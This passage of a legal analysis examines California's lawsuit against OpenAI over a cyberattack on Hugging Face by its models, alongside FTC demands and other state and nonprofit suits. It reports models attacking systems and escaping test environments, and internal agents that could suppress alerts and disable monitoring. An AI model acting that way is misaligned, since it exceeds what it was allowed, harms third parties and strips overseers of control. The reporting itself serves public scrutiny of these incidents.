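Bonta is seeking an injunction, an order to end the nuisance, the return of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026) describes the suit as seeking monetary damages, but the complaint's title refers to civil penalties and equitable relief. Damages compensate a victim such as Hugging Face, whereas civil penalties go to the government.

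If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. If it instead counted one misleading statement to each of a million Californian users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant. A judge can choose a lower amount, and must consider how serious the conduct was and what the defendant can afford.

Any penalty on the Foundation would come out of charitable assets. The state may also find it harder to prove a case against the Foundation than against the company. In *Emery v. Visa* (2002), a California court held that a defendant is liable under the Unfair Competition Law only for practices it personally took part in. Electing the company's board as a stockholder probably does not meet that standard. The state would have a better argument if the Foundation's safety committee had approved the tests or helped to write the assurances.

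The complaint's caption does not cite charity law or the California agreement. Charity law could still become part of the case, because violating another statute can count as an "unlawful" business practice.

The unfair-competition and nuisance laws apply directly to OpenAI Group, and a judge can apply them without deciding what "benefits all of humanity" means. Bonta could also use them against a laboratory that no charity controls. If he wins on these grounds, other AI companies will therefore learn more about their own duties than they would from a ruling on OpenAI's mission.

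### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. He told Boone (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026) that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions. He also said most of the incidents were low in severity and had little or no effect, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026).

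Pusateri is right that the problem is not limited to OpenAI, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have also said their models carried out similar attacks. But this is a poor defence to the deception claim, because a competitor's failure does not make OpenAI's statements true. It is more useful against the nuisance claim. If no laboratory knows how to contain such models reliably, OpenAI could argue that its precautions were reasonable for the time. The state could answer that a laboratory that cannot contain a model should not run it with a route to the internet.

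OpenAI could also point to its own warnings. The complaint acknowledges that the company has been talking about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Those warnings make it harder to claim that OpenAI hid the danger, but they also help prove that OpenAI knew about it.

OpenAI could also argue that an injunction is no longer necessary, since courts can refuse to ban conduct that has clearly stopped. On 26 August it reported that it was building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. But Bonta has evidence that the conduct may not have stopped. Boone reported that OpenAI later found internal agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

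The case has barely begun. Bonta repeated his accusations in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), but the court had not ruled by then. A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint, so OpenAI's first formal reply may not be due until mid-December or later.

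### The federal demands

The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands for documents about safety incidents, according to an Axios report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Axios relied on one person familiar with the investigation, so the exact scope is uncertain.

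A civil investigative demand works much like a subpoena. The company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw it, and if the company refuses to comply, the FTC can ask a court to enforce it. The demand doesn't mean the agency has found a violation, and the FTC hasn't announced a case against either company over these incidents.

The demand to Anthropic shows how this route differs from charity law. Anthropic has no charity regulator, but the FTC can still compare what the company tells customers about safety with the company's internal records.

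### Whether a court could change how models are tested

If a company's only violation is a misleading statement, the simplest remedy is to correct the statement. A company that falsely advertised sealed test environments could seal them, but it could also delete the claim and carry on testing as before. To make the company change its tests, the state has to show that they are unlawful, unfair or a nuisance, whatever the company said about them.

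Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026 under the state's deceptive practices law and for negligence, fraud and public nuisance. He is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September he also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

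After Florida filed the motion, Pusateri said that OpenAI had paused training its most capable models and would not resume until it had more safeguards. The pause is the clearest sign so far that litigation of this kind might affect development. But OpenAI was also dealing with the Hugging Face attack and pressure from other states, so Florida's motion may not have been the reason. No judge ordered the pause, so OpenAI could end it without court approval.

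In October eight more states sued OpenAI over alleged harm to ChatGPT users. They want penalties and an order barring the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure those models share human values. A judge would have trouble enforcing that condition because researchers have no agreed test for whether a model shares human values.

The broadest request came on 12 November, when four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI companies under California's Unfair Competition Law and asked the court to stop further development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 per cent.

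An AI company's public warnings of disaster may help to show that its models are dangerous, but they would weaken a claim that it deceived customers by reassuring them. The nonprofits therefore need the court to find that building the models is itself unlawful or unfair. A judge may well conclude that legislators should decide whether to halt an entire industry.

Bonta has a better chance of changing how models are tested because a court could tie an order to what went wrong at OpenAI. For example, the court could require OpenAI to cut off internet access during hacking tests, keep a person on duty who can shut the tests down, and report every escape to the state within 72 hours. An inspector could check each term without deciding how much risk humanity should accept.

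### How this route differs from charity law

| Law | Who can sue | What they must prove | Whether a vague promise is enough | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair Competition Law | Public prosecutors, or private parties that lost money or property | A statement likely to deceive, or another unlawful or unfair practice | Not for a deception claim | Injunction and restitution; up to $2,500 per violation in public cases |
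| Public nuisance | Public officials, or people with a special injury | A substantial and unreasonable interference with the public | No promise is necessary | Removal of the hazard |
| FTC Act | The FTC | A deceptive or unfair practice | Not for a deception claim | An order, then up to $53,088 per violation of it |
| SB 53 | California's attorney general | A breach of the company's framework, or a misleading statement about risk or compliance | Only if the framework is clear enough to break | Up to $1 million per violation |
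| Charitable trust law | The attorney general, directors and some donors | Use of charitable assets against the charity's purpose | Possibly, in an extreme case | Orders on conduct, removal of directors or return of assets |

A company can reduce its exposure to a deception claim by saying less. If OpenAI loses to California, lawyers for OpenAI and its competitors may advise against publishing detailed descriptions of safety tests, and outsiders would then know less. SB 53 limits this problem by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework. A charity is still bound by the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, even if it says less publicly.

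Deception law also tends to take effect later than charity law. Bonta sued four months after the attack, when he could compare OpenAI's assurances with what had happened. The Foundation's safety committee can hold back a model because of what the model might do, before it has caused harm or the company has misled anyone.
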